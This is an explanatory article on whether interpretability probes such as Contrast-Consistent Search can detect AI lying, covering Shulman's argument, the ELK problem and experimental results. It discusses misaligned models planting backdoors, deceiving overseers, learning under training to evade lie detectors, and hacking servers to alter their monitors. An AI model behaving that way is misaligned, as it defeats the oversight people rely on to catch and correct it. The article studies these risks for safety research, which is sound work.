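# Neural lie detectors: can interpretability reveal whether an AI is being honest?

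## The proposal to read an AI's honesty from its internal activity

A neural lie detector is a proposed tool that would judge whether an AI system is being honest from the numbers it computes internally, without relying on what it says. The idea comes from interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks. Researchers have built and tested early versions since 2022, and the researcher Carl Shulman argued for the idea in 2023. Researchers still disagree about whether such a tool can read a model's beliefs, and whether it would keep working on a model that had a reason to conceal something.

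Asking a model whether it is being honest is simpler than reading its internal activity, but the answer may be unreliable. A language model learns to write by imitating human text, and developers then usually adjust it to give answers people rate highly. When people cannot check an answer, a convincing falsehood earns the same rating as the truth. In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a model that has learned to give whichever answer the questioner is most likely to believe. When asked whether it is now being completely honest, it says yes, because the questioner is most likely to believe that. Even so, some variation on asking the model what it thinks is the most common approach in practice, according to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

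### Truth, belief and honesty

Suppose a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. This is false, but it is an honest mistake if the model learned the wrong capital in training. The model has lied if its network holds the information that the capital is Canberra and uses it in other answers, but the model says Sydney anyway. A model can even lie with a true sentence, if it believes the capital is Sydney and says Canberra.

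Researchers usually call a model truthful if what it says is correct and honest if it says what it believes. "Belief" here means information that a model holds and uses, and it does not imply consciousness. Fact-checking cannot replace lie detection, because the same false statement can be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research group FAR.AI, accordingly defines a lie detection method as one that takes a statement and classifies whether it is a lie "for the model in question".

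### Activations and probes

A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers and transforms that list through many layers. Researchers call these lists activations. In a large model, each layer produces thousands of numbers per word. Whoever runs the model can record all of them, but it is hard to know what they mean.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these recordings, leaving the model unchanged. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Alexander gives a toy example in *The Story So Far*, his 2026 guide to interpretability on Astral Codex Ten. A researcher averages the activations of a three-neuron network over many texts about cats and gets (0.8, 0, 0.35). With those numbers as weights, a new text with activations (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.70. A text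 with activations (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores 0.08 and is probably about something else. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far a text's activations lie along it.

A lie detector of this kind would need a truth direction, along which true and false statements separate. Researchers can train a linear probe to look for one, using examples that people have labelled (supervised training) or examples without labels (unsupervised training). Either way, the probe finds a correlation, and if the true and false examples also differed in topic or phrasing, it may have picked up on that difference. Alexander writes that a linear probe is at best "a primitive lie detector". He adds that a model may hold several versions of a concept in different directions, and that the researcher's examples may cover only some of them.

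### Shulman's argument

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, from June 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Shulman how likely a forcible AI takeover was. Shulman said one in four or one in five, depending on the day. Patel was surprised that he was not more pessimistic. Shulman explained that this was partly because developers have tools for exposing a conspiring AI, including neural lie detectors, that no government has ever had for exposing human conspirators.

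A misaligned model, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of the people who built it, might intend to hide a backdoor in software it writes for them. It would have to work out when to act and how to tell a real opportunity from a test its developers have staged. Shulman therefore argued that, at least some of the time, "the knowledge is present in the system". He allowed for a kind of doublethink, in which the model has some other account of its interest in backdoors, but he thought it plausible that a plotting model would know what it was doing.

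The proposal applies mainly to deliberate deception. A model that misleads people because it learned a falsehood need not contain any information that its claim is false. Even when a model does contain that information, it could store it in a form that no simple probe can detect.

Shulman proposed to bridge that gap with experiments. Developers can look for "correlates and predictors" of lying and check what they find, because they can produce the lies themselves. They can train AIs to present truths and falsehoods, or legitimate software and software containing a trojan, as convincingly as possible, and then test different methods for telling the two apart. In another of his examples, developers train a model to break into an isolated computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen. If the banana appears, everyone can see that the model got past the safeguards, even if nobody understands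 how. Nobody could experiment so freely on an actual takeover, where one failure might be irrecoverable, so Shulman planned to learn from weaker systems first and generalise from there.

Lies that a model tells on instruction may differ from lies it tells for its own ends. *Lie and deception detectors*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, includes the criticism that it is unclear whether a model playing the role of a liar has any deceptive intent. A detector could learn to recognise role-playing and miss intentional deception.

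Shulman estimated in 2023 that perhaps a few hundred people were trying to avert an AI catastrophe. But if dangerous motives develop late in training, developers will by then have capable AI assistants to help strengthen the detectors. He thought even an untrusted assistant could be useful, because people can verify many ideas they could not have come up with themselves. For example, a suspect model might propose a way to disturb its own network so that it hallucinates that its checks for a staged test have found nothing. Developers could then run the experiment and see whether the model did what it was forbidden to do. In March 2023, Alexander had similarly suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* that people could try an untrusted AI's interpretability method on many different test AIs to see if it worked.

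All of this assumes the developers still control their computers. A lie detector is software, as Shulman said early in the interview, and an AI that had hacked the servers could alter the procedures that monitor it.

### The polygraph objection

Patel objected that a man who was shocked every time a lie detector caught him would learn to control his sweating and heartbeat, and asked, "wouldn't he just become a better liar?" Shulman replied that polygraphs detect physiological signs, which people can manipulate by biting a lip, for instance. This implies a contrast with a detector that reads the computation behind the lie. Patel responded that gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps towards whatever earns reward, would surely train the model to lie better too.

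Shulman replied that the first task was to create a detector that works. He added that developers can also reward an AI for finding ways to trick itself into displaying bad behaviour, so a plotting AI would have to keep handing over evidence against itself, which no human conspiracy has had to do. That is a reasonable point about conspiracies, but it does not fully answer Patel's question. If anything, the comparison with a human favours Patel, because a person taking a polygraph cannot rewire his brain the way gradient descent can rewire a network. Astral Codex Ten describes how this might happen. If training penalises activations along the direction that represents a concept, but still rewards work that needs the concept, the network ends up storing it somewhere else. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a later paper from FAR.AI, reports that models trained with lie detectors became honest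 under some conditions and evaded the detectors under others.

A few minutes after the exchange, Shulman proposed testing this by training AIs to tell people that the sky is green while a lie detector monitors them, and continuing gradient descent to see whether they eventually learn to fool it. Because everyone knows the statement is false, any failure of the detector would be obvious. Shulman said that such a failure would be "really valuable information to know". It would show that existing detectors could not be relied on against an AI takeover, which could justify governments in holding back development and steer researchers towards detectors that a model cannot simply learn to evade.

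If a detector stops flagging a model's claim that the sky is green after enough training to say so, the model might have learned to hide its belief, or the training might have changed what the network represents about the sky. A detector that still flags the claim has passed the test only for that model and that amount of training.

### Who else shares the hope

Shulman gave one example of existing work, by the machine-learning researcher Collin Burns. He called it a "quite early example" of identifying, without supervision, aspects of a network that are "correlated with things being true or false". The work was Contrast-Consistent Search, the method that *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) used to look for a truth direction without labels. Burns hoped that such methods would also work on systems that know more than people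 do, since they do not depend on human judgements of what is true. He assumed that the model does not actively obscure its internal representations, and he did not claim to have shown that the method would catch a model that deceives.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discusses the same hope as part of "digital neuroscience" in Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. The lowest level of success he describes, "basic mind-reading", includes finding out whether an AI has internal representations of beliefs that contradict its statements. He puts the chance of reaching that level at around 50/50 if AI capable of transforming the world is less than a decade away, and would expect success if it is several decades away. A detector would give early warning of a deceptive system even if it could not help to fix the system. But he also sees a form of Patel's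 problem, because developers who shut down or penalise every system that looks unsafe on the inside may select for systems that only look safe. He guesses that manipulating one's own "digital brain" is quite a bit harder than behaving deceptively.

Alexander has become somewhat less enthusiastic. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Road To Honest AI*, he discussed work by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues, who recorded a model's internal activity as it did the same tasks honestly and dishonestly, and extracted a direction that seemed to represent honesty. He was impressed by this "makeshift lie detector", but warned that noticing AI plots helps only if people take them seriously. He also concluded that models are lying when they "hallucinate" false information, because the honesty signal drops when they do. That conclusion is premature, since the signal might drop because the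 model is unsure of its answer and is guessing rather than lying.

Shulman returned to the purpose of AI lie detection in a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. If officials ask ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, for example, it might recommend rules that favour OpenAI. Shulman said societies will need ways to "trust, verify, and test claims of honest AI advice", and he thought AI could become more transparent than human advisers. Lie detection would therefore be useful in situations far less extreme than an AI takeover, though this is not further evidence that detectors will work.

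### Eliciting latent knowledge

The clearest account of why a model's beliefs are hard to determine is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that predates Shulman's interview. It describes the problem of how to train a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. Researchers call this the ELK problem.

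In their example, an AI operates the machinery of a vault that guards a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The footage would still look perfect, but the predictor must in some sense have registered the tampering, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show afterwards.

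So the developers add a second output to the predictor, the reporter, which draws on the same internal computation and answers questions in plain language. They train it on easy cases, where people are confident of what happened, and hope that it will also answer honestly in the hard ones. Christiano and his co-authors describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator looks up what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and says that. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compare their answers to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?":

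| Predicted footage | Predicted reality | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond on the pedestal | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond on the pedestal | Diamond gone | Yes | No |

The training data contain only cases that people judge correctly. In these cases the two reporters give the same answers, so they have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Nothing in the data favours the honest one. If the people who label the data make a mistake, the human simulator has the lower loss because it copies the mistake. One simple fix ARC considered was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the simulator says yes in both rows of the table, but a reporter could earn that reward by answering at random.

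Translating the predictor's knowledge into human concepts is also hard in itself. The predictor might track what occupies each point in space without having a concept of "inside the vault", so an honest reporter would have to build that concept from the spatial information. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, identifies this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. ARC counts even one plausible case of failure against a training method. The two-reporter argument therefore shows that the obvious method could fail, but not how often it would in practice.

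A lie detector that compares what a model says with what it believes must first determine what the model believes, so it faces the same problem. A probe trained on statements that people have labelled true or false is a small reporter. It may learn what the model believes or what people would say, and nobody can tell which from questions that people answer correctly. Researchers at Anthropic have observed that an honest version of a model could classify the original's lies, and that a good lie detector could perhaps help to train an honest version, if the detector were robust enough to train against.

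A detector might avoid the problem by responding to the act of deceiving, without first establishing what the model believes about the world. Shulman's argument that a plotter knows it is plotting supports such a detector. But the detector would not help with the vault, where the diamond is gone but the predictor may not intend to deceive anyone.

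## Results on question-answering data: Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns wanted a method that needed no human labels, because he expected future models to encode facts that nobody could label. One alternative, which *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) calls easy-to-hard generalisation, is to train on questions people can check and hope that the training carries over to harder ones. Burns argued that an unsupervised method treats both kinds of question the same way, so if it works on questions people can answer, that is some evidence that it will work on questions they cannot.

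Burns acknowledged a weakness in this argument. A model that learned from human text may represent only what a human would say is true, while a superhuman model might also represent its own beliefs. A method that finds the human view in today's models could still find that view in later ones. He hoped to distinguish the two eventually, assuming that a model contains only a few directions that behave like truth.

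Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) replaces labels with the logical rule that exactly one of "Yes" and "No" is the right answer to a clear yes-or-no question.

### How the method works

Researchers first write each question twice, once with each answer. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes the contrast pair "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", which Burns and colleagues call x+ and x−. One of the two is correct, but the method does not need labels showing which. The researchers then run the model on both texts and record the activations at the last word, usually in the final layer.

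Every x+ ends in "Yes" and every x− ends in "No", so a probe that detected only the last word would give opposite outputs for the two halves of every pair, just as a truth probe would. To prevent this, Burns and his co-authors subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and do the same separately for the "No" texts.

Suppose one activation is around 3 for texts ending in "Yes" and around −3 for texts ending in "No", and is 1 higher if the text is correct and 1 lower if it is incorrect. Correct and incorrect "Yes" texts then have the values 4 and 2, and correct and incorrect "No" texts have −2 and −4. If half of each group is correct, the group averages are 3 and −3, and subtracting each group's average leaves 1 for every correct text and −1 for every incorrect text. The subtraction removes only the average effect of the last word, so some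 of that effect can remain if "Yes" affects the activations differently in different questions.

A linear probe then computes a weighted sum of the adjusted activations, adds a constant, and passes the result z through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 becomes 0.5, and a sum of 2.2 becomes about 0.9. The method treats the output, p(x), as the probability that text x is correct. The weights start out random, so at first these probabilities mean nothing. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

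- Consistency loss: [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]²
- Confidence loss: min{p(x+), p(x−)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, so it would be zero for a probe that gave 0.5 to every text. The confidence loss is zero only if at least one of the two probabilities is zero, so it penalises that probe. The confidence loss would also be zero for a probe that gave 0 to every text and so rejected both answers to every question, but the consistency loss for that probe would be 1.

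To answer a question, the method averages p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes". If p(x+) is 0.9 and p(x−) is 0.2, the average of 0.9 and 0.8 is 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. If both probabilities are 0.5, the consistency loss is 0 but the confidence loss is 0.25, so training moves the probe away from that solution.

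The losses don't determine which end of the direction means "true". A probe that gives 0.9 to correct texts and 0.1 to incorrect ones has the same losses as a probe that does the reverse. In principle, compound statements could show which end is which. If two statements fall into different groups, one of them is false, so the claim that both are true is also false. The group that claim falls into is therefore the false one.

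In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues simply scored both possible labellings against the correct answers and reported the better score. A probe that was right 30% of the time would therefore count as right 70% of the time, and no score on a test set could fall below 50%. Although they trained the probe without labels, they used the correct answers to choose between the two labellings.

### Accuracy in 2022

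The researchers tested six language models on ten datasets. The tasks included judging whether a review was positive, identifying the topic of a news article, choosing the more plausible ending to a story and deciding whether one sentence implied another. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained on 60% of them and tested on the rest. Because small changes in wording can alter a model's answers, they phrased each task in about nine ways.

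For comparison, the researchers recorded which answer each model assigned a higher probability when given no worked examples (zero-shot prompting). Some models are biased towards one answer whatever the question, so they calibrated these results by shifting the threshold until each model gave each answer half the time. They also trained a linear probe with the correct labels to estimate the highest accuracy CCS could reach. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

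| Model | Model's own answers, calibrated | CCS | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| Average without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The averages leave out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat the models' own answers by four points on average, but it did worse on RoBERTa, and T5 accounts for more than half of the total gain. CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the models' own answers and the labelled probe. Part of the remaining gap exists because the labelled probe also learns what each dataset counts as a correct answer, not because CCS missed knowledge.

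All six models date from 2019 to 2021 and are far weaker than those of 2026. An error rate of 29% on ordinary questions would also be far too high for a lie detector. Burns was surprised that the method worked at all, because he had not been sure that anyone could separate true from false answers in unlabelled activations better than chance.

He and his co-authors also tested whether CCS had found something more general than a quirk of each dataset. When they trained it only on Amazon product reviews and tested it on the other tasks, its accuracy averaged 71.8%, slightly higher than when they trained it on each task separately. So the same direction was useful for quite different questions. This is consistent with a general representation of truth, but equally consistent with a general representation of what people consider true.

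CCS might also have simply recovered the answer the model was about to give. To test this, the researchers took a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words and moved the proposed answer to the middle of the text, so that the model's output at the last word should reveal little about it. On the Amazon reviews, CCS was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 71.6% for a method based on the model's outputs. In this case, at least, the activations contained information hard to obtain from the outputs.

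### When the prompt misleads the model

A lie detector has to work when a model's answers are false. Burns and colleagues tried to make models answer falsely by putting a series of absurd answers before each question, including that the 1992 Olympics were held on the moon and that Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955. Language models tend to imitate the text they are given, so the researchers hoped the models would answer wrongly even if they had the right information.

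UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is the closest the paper comes to catching a model whose answers differ from what it represents internally, but the result comes from only one model. None of the other five lost more than three points of accuracy in its own answers, and two improved, so they barely tested whether CCS stays accurate when a model gives more false answers. On DeBERTa, CCS lost 3.1 points, while the model's own answers lost only 0.8.

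Even the UnifiedQA result is ambiguous. The researchers found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the model may have done worse because the prompt was strange rather than because it was imitating falsehoods. The result also depended on whether CCS used activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the question, or its decoder, which produces the answer. CCS's accuracy held up on the encoder's activations but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on the decoder's, much as the accuracy of the model's own answers did.

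A later paper, *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives more reason for caution. The researchers used labelled questions to find a factuality direction in Gemma 3, an open model from Google. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. After that, false answers to new science questions scored as more factual than true ones. The direction may have tracked only which answer was appropriate, so the researchers added opposite-day examples to the training data and found a direction that still worked after the opposite-day prompt. When they replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discussed its own consciousness, the new direction still worked on general science but reversed on questions about the conversation's topic.

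These probes were supervised, so the problem is not unique to CCS. A probe can stay accurate under one misleading prompt and fail under another. It is also unclear whether the model had changed its belief or was representing what its role in the conversation required.

### What Burns did not claim

In December 2022 Burns listed several things the paper did not show, besides whether CCS would catch a deceptive model. It did not show that existing models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense, or that anyone could distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say. It also did not recover any superhuman knowledge. He wrote that there was a lack of good tests for recovering such knowledge and for detecting deception. He regarded CCS as a prototype and noted that it still sometimes did no better than guessing.

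The paper gives the example of an AI trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players profit from lying to each other. Such an AI might represent internally that it was lying, and CCS might then detect the contradiction with what it said, but the researchers did not test this. They also noted that the method requires a model that can judge whether a text is true and does so while processing it. A person can know that cats are mammals without judging the truth of every sentence about cats, and the researchers could not say when a model makes such judgments. These requirements make their approach more modest than ARC's worst-case treatment of eliciting latent knowledge.

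### CCS on newer models

Burns later co-wrote *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), which took a different approach. The researchers had a model search for a set of labels that did not contradict each other and that it could predict from one another, then trained the model on those labels. With models from Meta's Llama 3 family, this method reached 90.9% accuracy on a dataset of common misconceptions, 77.0% on judging solutions to maths problems and 68.0% on choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies. CCS reached 63.0%, 67.0% and 53.0%, even though the researchers reported results for its best layer and the better of its two labellings.

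The new method is more accurate, but it is not a probe and depends on what the model predicts. Burns designed CCS to avoid using the model's outputs because a model that lies could make them misleading. Higher accuracy on these datasets therefore does not make the new method a better lie detector.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) examines why CCS works on some datasets and not others. Schouten and Bloem ran CCS on Llama 2, an older Meta model, from 30 random starting points. On statements about which country a city is in, its accuracy was 99% from every starting point. On one set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%, depending only on the starting point.

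They also removed each loss in turn, using five datasets on which CCS had done well. Without the consistency loss, average accuracy stayed between 81% and 100%. Without the confidence loss, it fell to between 60% and 70%, and it did not recover when the researchers ruled out the useless 0.5 solution by other means. They found that the confidence loss also steers the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. In these tests, favouring those directions mattered more than requiring the two probabilities to add up to one.

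The most prominent difference between the halves of a contrast pair may have nothing to do with truth. On COPA, a dataset of questions about which of two sentences is the more likely cause or effect of a third, CCS did little better than guessing. Schouten and Bloem replaced CCS's two losses with a calculation that ranks directions by how strongly the halves of each pair contrast. In one COPA item, a man cuts into a queue, and the possible effects are that the narrator confronts him or smiles at him. The top direction separated unpleasant outcomes, such as the confrontation, from pleasant ones, such as the smile, regardless of which was correct. The second-ranked direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, so the activations did contain information about the right answer, but pleasantness contrasted more strongly.

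## Proofs and controlled tests of whether the method finds knowledge

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), mostly from Google DeepMind, proved that the two losses CCS uses are not specific to truth. They then added distractions to prompts to see what the probes would find. They concluded that existing unsupervised methods find whatever feature of the activations is most prominent, whether or not it is knowledge.

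### Why any yes-or-no feature satisfies the losses

The first theorem applies to any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the right answer is "Yes" or whether the question contains an even number of letters. For every such feature, the probe with p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h has a total loss of zero.

The proof substitutes these values into the losses. The consistency loss becomes [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0. The confidence loss becomes min{h, 1 − h}², which is also 0 because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. The probe's answer is the average of p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), which both equal h, so the probe reports h.

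Suppose researchers end a random half of the prompts with "Shed" and the rest with "Banana", and let h be 1 for "Shed".

| Last word | p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shed | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | min{1, 0}² = 0 | Yes |
| Banana | 0 | 1 | [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 | min{0, 1}² = 0 | No |

This probe outputs "Yes" for every question followed by "Shed", and its loss is as low as that of a perfect truth probe.

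According to the second theorem, for any probe, even an imperfect one, and any chosen set of yes-or-no answers, there is another probe that gives those answers with exactly the same loss. The theorem applies to a slightly corrected confidence loss, which treats probabilities near 1 as just as confident as those near 0. Schouten and Bloem make the same point informally when they say that one would expect this kind of consistency from every yes-or-no variable.

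The theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. The "Shed" probe must give a high output for "Yes" with "Shed" and for "No" with "Banana", and a low output for the other two combinations. A linear probe can do this only if the network's activations already represent the combination of answer and extra word, because no weighted sum of the two separate features produces that pattern.

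Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* how such a combination can mislead a probe. Suppose the answers are "positive" and "negative", and one activation has the values in the second column below. Its average is 3 for the "positive" texts and −3 for the "negative" ones. CCS subtracts these averages, which leaves the values in the third column.

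| End of the text | Activation | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Shed | 4 | 1 |
| positive. Banana | 2 | −1 |
| negative. Shed | −4 | −1 |
| negative. Banana | −2 | 1 |

The "Shed" probe is a linear probe that reads this one activation. CCS may find either this probe or a truth probe, depending on the model, the prompt and the training procedure. Farquhar and colleagues argue that there is no good reason to expect any of these to make CCS more likely to find knowledge.

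### Distracting words and opinions

The researchers tested three models: Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B (which Burns had also used) and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained further to follow instructions. They compared CCS with two standard unsupervised methods that also use contrast pairs. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the differences between the two halves of each pair vary most. K-means sorts these differences into two clusters. The researchers ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported every run, whereas Burns and his co-authors had reported only the run with the lowest loss.

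In the first experiment, Chinchilla processed film reviews, and the probes had to tell positive reviews from negative ones. CCS, PCA and k-means all did well on ordinary prompts. When the prompts ended in "Banana" or "Shed", accuracy fell to 50%, which is no better than guessing. PCA and k-means separated the prompts by the added word instead, and many of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. On a dataset about the topics of texts, however, PCA and k-means still found the right topic, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the word. T5-FLAN-XXL was also more resistant to the added words.

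The second experiment used a more natural distraction than ending reviews with "Shed". The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. It then ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". On Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough on Chinchilla and T5-11B, but several were needed on T5-FLAN-XXL.

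These probes resemble ELK's human simulator, the reporter that outputs what a person would believe. But Farquhar and his co-authors caution that a probe could get the same score by detecting whether two words match, since Alice's opinion and the final answer are both either "positive" or "negative". The experiment shows that the probes missed the sentiment, but it doesn't show that they found a representation of Alice's beliefs.

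The third experiment removed the matching words. Alice identified the topics of several texts, and the prompt explained that she always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt did not include her opinion on the final text. When that text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave the wrong answer Alice would give, but they were accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate on companies too.

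This result is the weakest. The probes on T5-FLAN-XXL stayed accurate, and when Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment on three models, ordinary CCS did well. The right answer is also unclear, because the final text has the form "Alice says 'Choice 1'". If Alice always answers wrongly about companies, a text that says she gives the wrong choice is true.

The fourth experiment, which added no distraction, compared three prompts on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions. One prompt was plain, one asked for literal answers free of popular myths, and one attributed such answers to a Professor Smith. Both longer prompts improved accuracy on Chinchilla, especially for PCA and k-means, though the differences were less systematic on the other models. Farquhar and his co-authors argue that such instructions should not affect a method that detects knowledge.

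A similar experiment by Laurito and his colleagues suggests that the instructions don't help by making the model represent the answer more clearly. On Mistral-7B, a small open model, CCS was right 66% of the time with the plain prompt, 73% with the literal one and 76% with the professor prompt. A probe trained with labels scored 81% with all three, so information about the right answer was equally available each time. CCS, which uses no labels, was worse at finding it with the plain prompt.

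### Whether consistency does any work

Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. The researcher Scott Emmons had pointed out in May 2023 that PCA was about 97–98% as effective as CCS in Burns's own results, which suggested that CCS's accuracy came mostly from the contrast pairs and little from the consistency loss. Schouten and Bloem later found that CCS stayed accurate without that loss, which supports his interpretation.

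Farquhar and his co-authors say PCA ignores consistency entirely, so they take its agreement with CCS as a sign that future methods built on other principles may behave similarly. The mathematics in Laurito and colleagues' paper weakens that inference. Let X and Y be the positions of the two halves of a pair along some direction, after the subtraction step. PCA finds the direction with the largest average value of (X − Y)², which equals X² + Y² − 2XY. The first two terms are large if both halves are far from zero, much as the confidence loss requires. The last term adds to the total if X and Y have opposite signs, which is a form of consistency. For example, the total is 16 if X is 2 and Y is −2, but 0 if both are 2. PCA and CCS therefore favor similar directions, and their agreement is only weak evidence about methods built on other principles.

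The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised a more general objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). According to Farquhar and colleagues' summary, the pair found that CCS sometimes learns features uncorrelated with truth, and argued that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a method has identified truth. A person who is wrong about everything could still have perfectly consistent beliefs.

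### How many features behave like truth

Burns expected a model to have few truth-like features, so he hoped to tell its own beliefs from human ones. He thought a model might represent whether Bill Gates would believe a statement, for example, but probably only if prompted to. Researchers could find one truth-like direction, then search for others uncorrelated with it, which would leave a short list of candidates. Burns usually imagined between two and eight, and thought that even a thousand would not make much difference.

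He suggested identifying the model's own beliefs by asking questions so hard that people have no opinion on them. A direction that represents human opinion should give probabilities near 50% on those questions, while one that represents a superhuman model's beliefs should give confident answers.

Farquhar and his co-authors expect the list to be long, because a model can better predict internet text if it represents what different political groups, cultures, famous people and followers of various superstitions believe. They also doubt that further logical tests would single out the model's own beliefs, because a simulated person's beliefs would pass many of the same tests. A later variant of CCS, by Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, adds one such test, which checks whether a model's internal representations stay consistent when a harmful statement is turned into a matching safe one. A simulated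 person with stable views about harm could pass this test too.

The number of probes that satisfy the losses depends on how a network stores facts. If it stored 20 unrelated facts along 20 separate directions, a linear probe could label each fact true or false independently. More than a million probes (2²⁰) would then satisfy the losses, and only one would be right about every fact. If the network stored all 20 facts along one shared direction, only the truth probe and its reverse would satisfy them. Real networks are probably somewhere in between. The researcher Fabien Roger had already constructed several different probes with low CCS loss and high accuracy.

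The experiments with Alice do not settle the dispute, because her opinions were in the prompt, a case where Burns also expected extra features. But they are a problem for lie detection even if he is right about ordinary questions. A model that deceives someone has to keep track of what that person believes, so a second set of beliefs is likely to be present when a lie detector is most needed.

### Removing the distractions

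Laurito and colleagues tried to repair CCS by changing the subtraction step. They average the activations of the two halves of each contrast pair, which should cancel most of what differs between the halves, including which one is correct, but keep what they share, such as the word "Shed". They then group pairs with similar averages into clusters. Within each cluster, they subtract the average activation of the "positive" texts from each positive text's activations, and do the same for the "negative" texts.

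In the earlier example, the averages are 4 and −4 in the "Shed" cluster and 2 and −2 in the "Banana" cluster. Subtracting them leaves 0 in all four cases, so the probe can no longer use that activation to tell the words apart. The table gives the percentages of correct answers on Mistral-7B.

| Test | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
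| Random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| Misconceptions, plain prompt | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 | 81 |

Clustering removed much of the effect of random words. It helped CCS but not PCA when Alice gave her opinion, and it made no real difference to how sensitive the methods were to wording. The researchers say clustering does not distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a person the model is simulating. They also found the original problem less severe than Farquhar and his co-authors had. On Mistral-7B, few of the ordinary CCS probes learned Alice's opinion, although their accuracy on the reviews was poor.

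### Models trained to make mistakes

Unlike these tests, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) used models trained to give wrong answers. The researchers trained them to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". For example, in Bob's version of addition, a sum counts as correct if its first digit is one too high. The researchers trained eight models on each of 12 datasets, 96 in total.

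They then trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. This imitates a situation in which people can check a model's answers to simple questions but cannot trust its answers to difficult ones. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best probe trained on Alice's easy questions used labels and contrast pairs. It scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, closing about 75% of the gap between those two scores.

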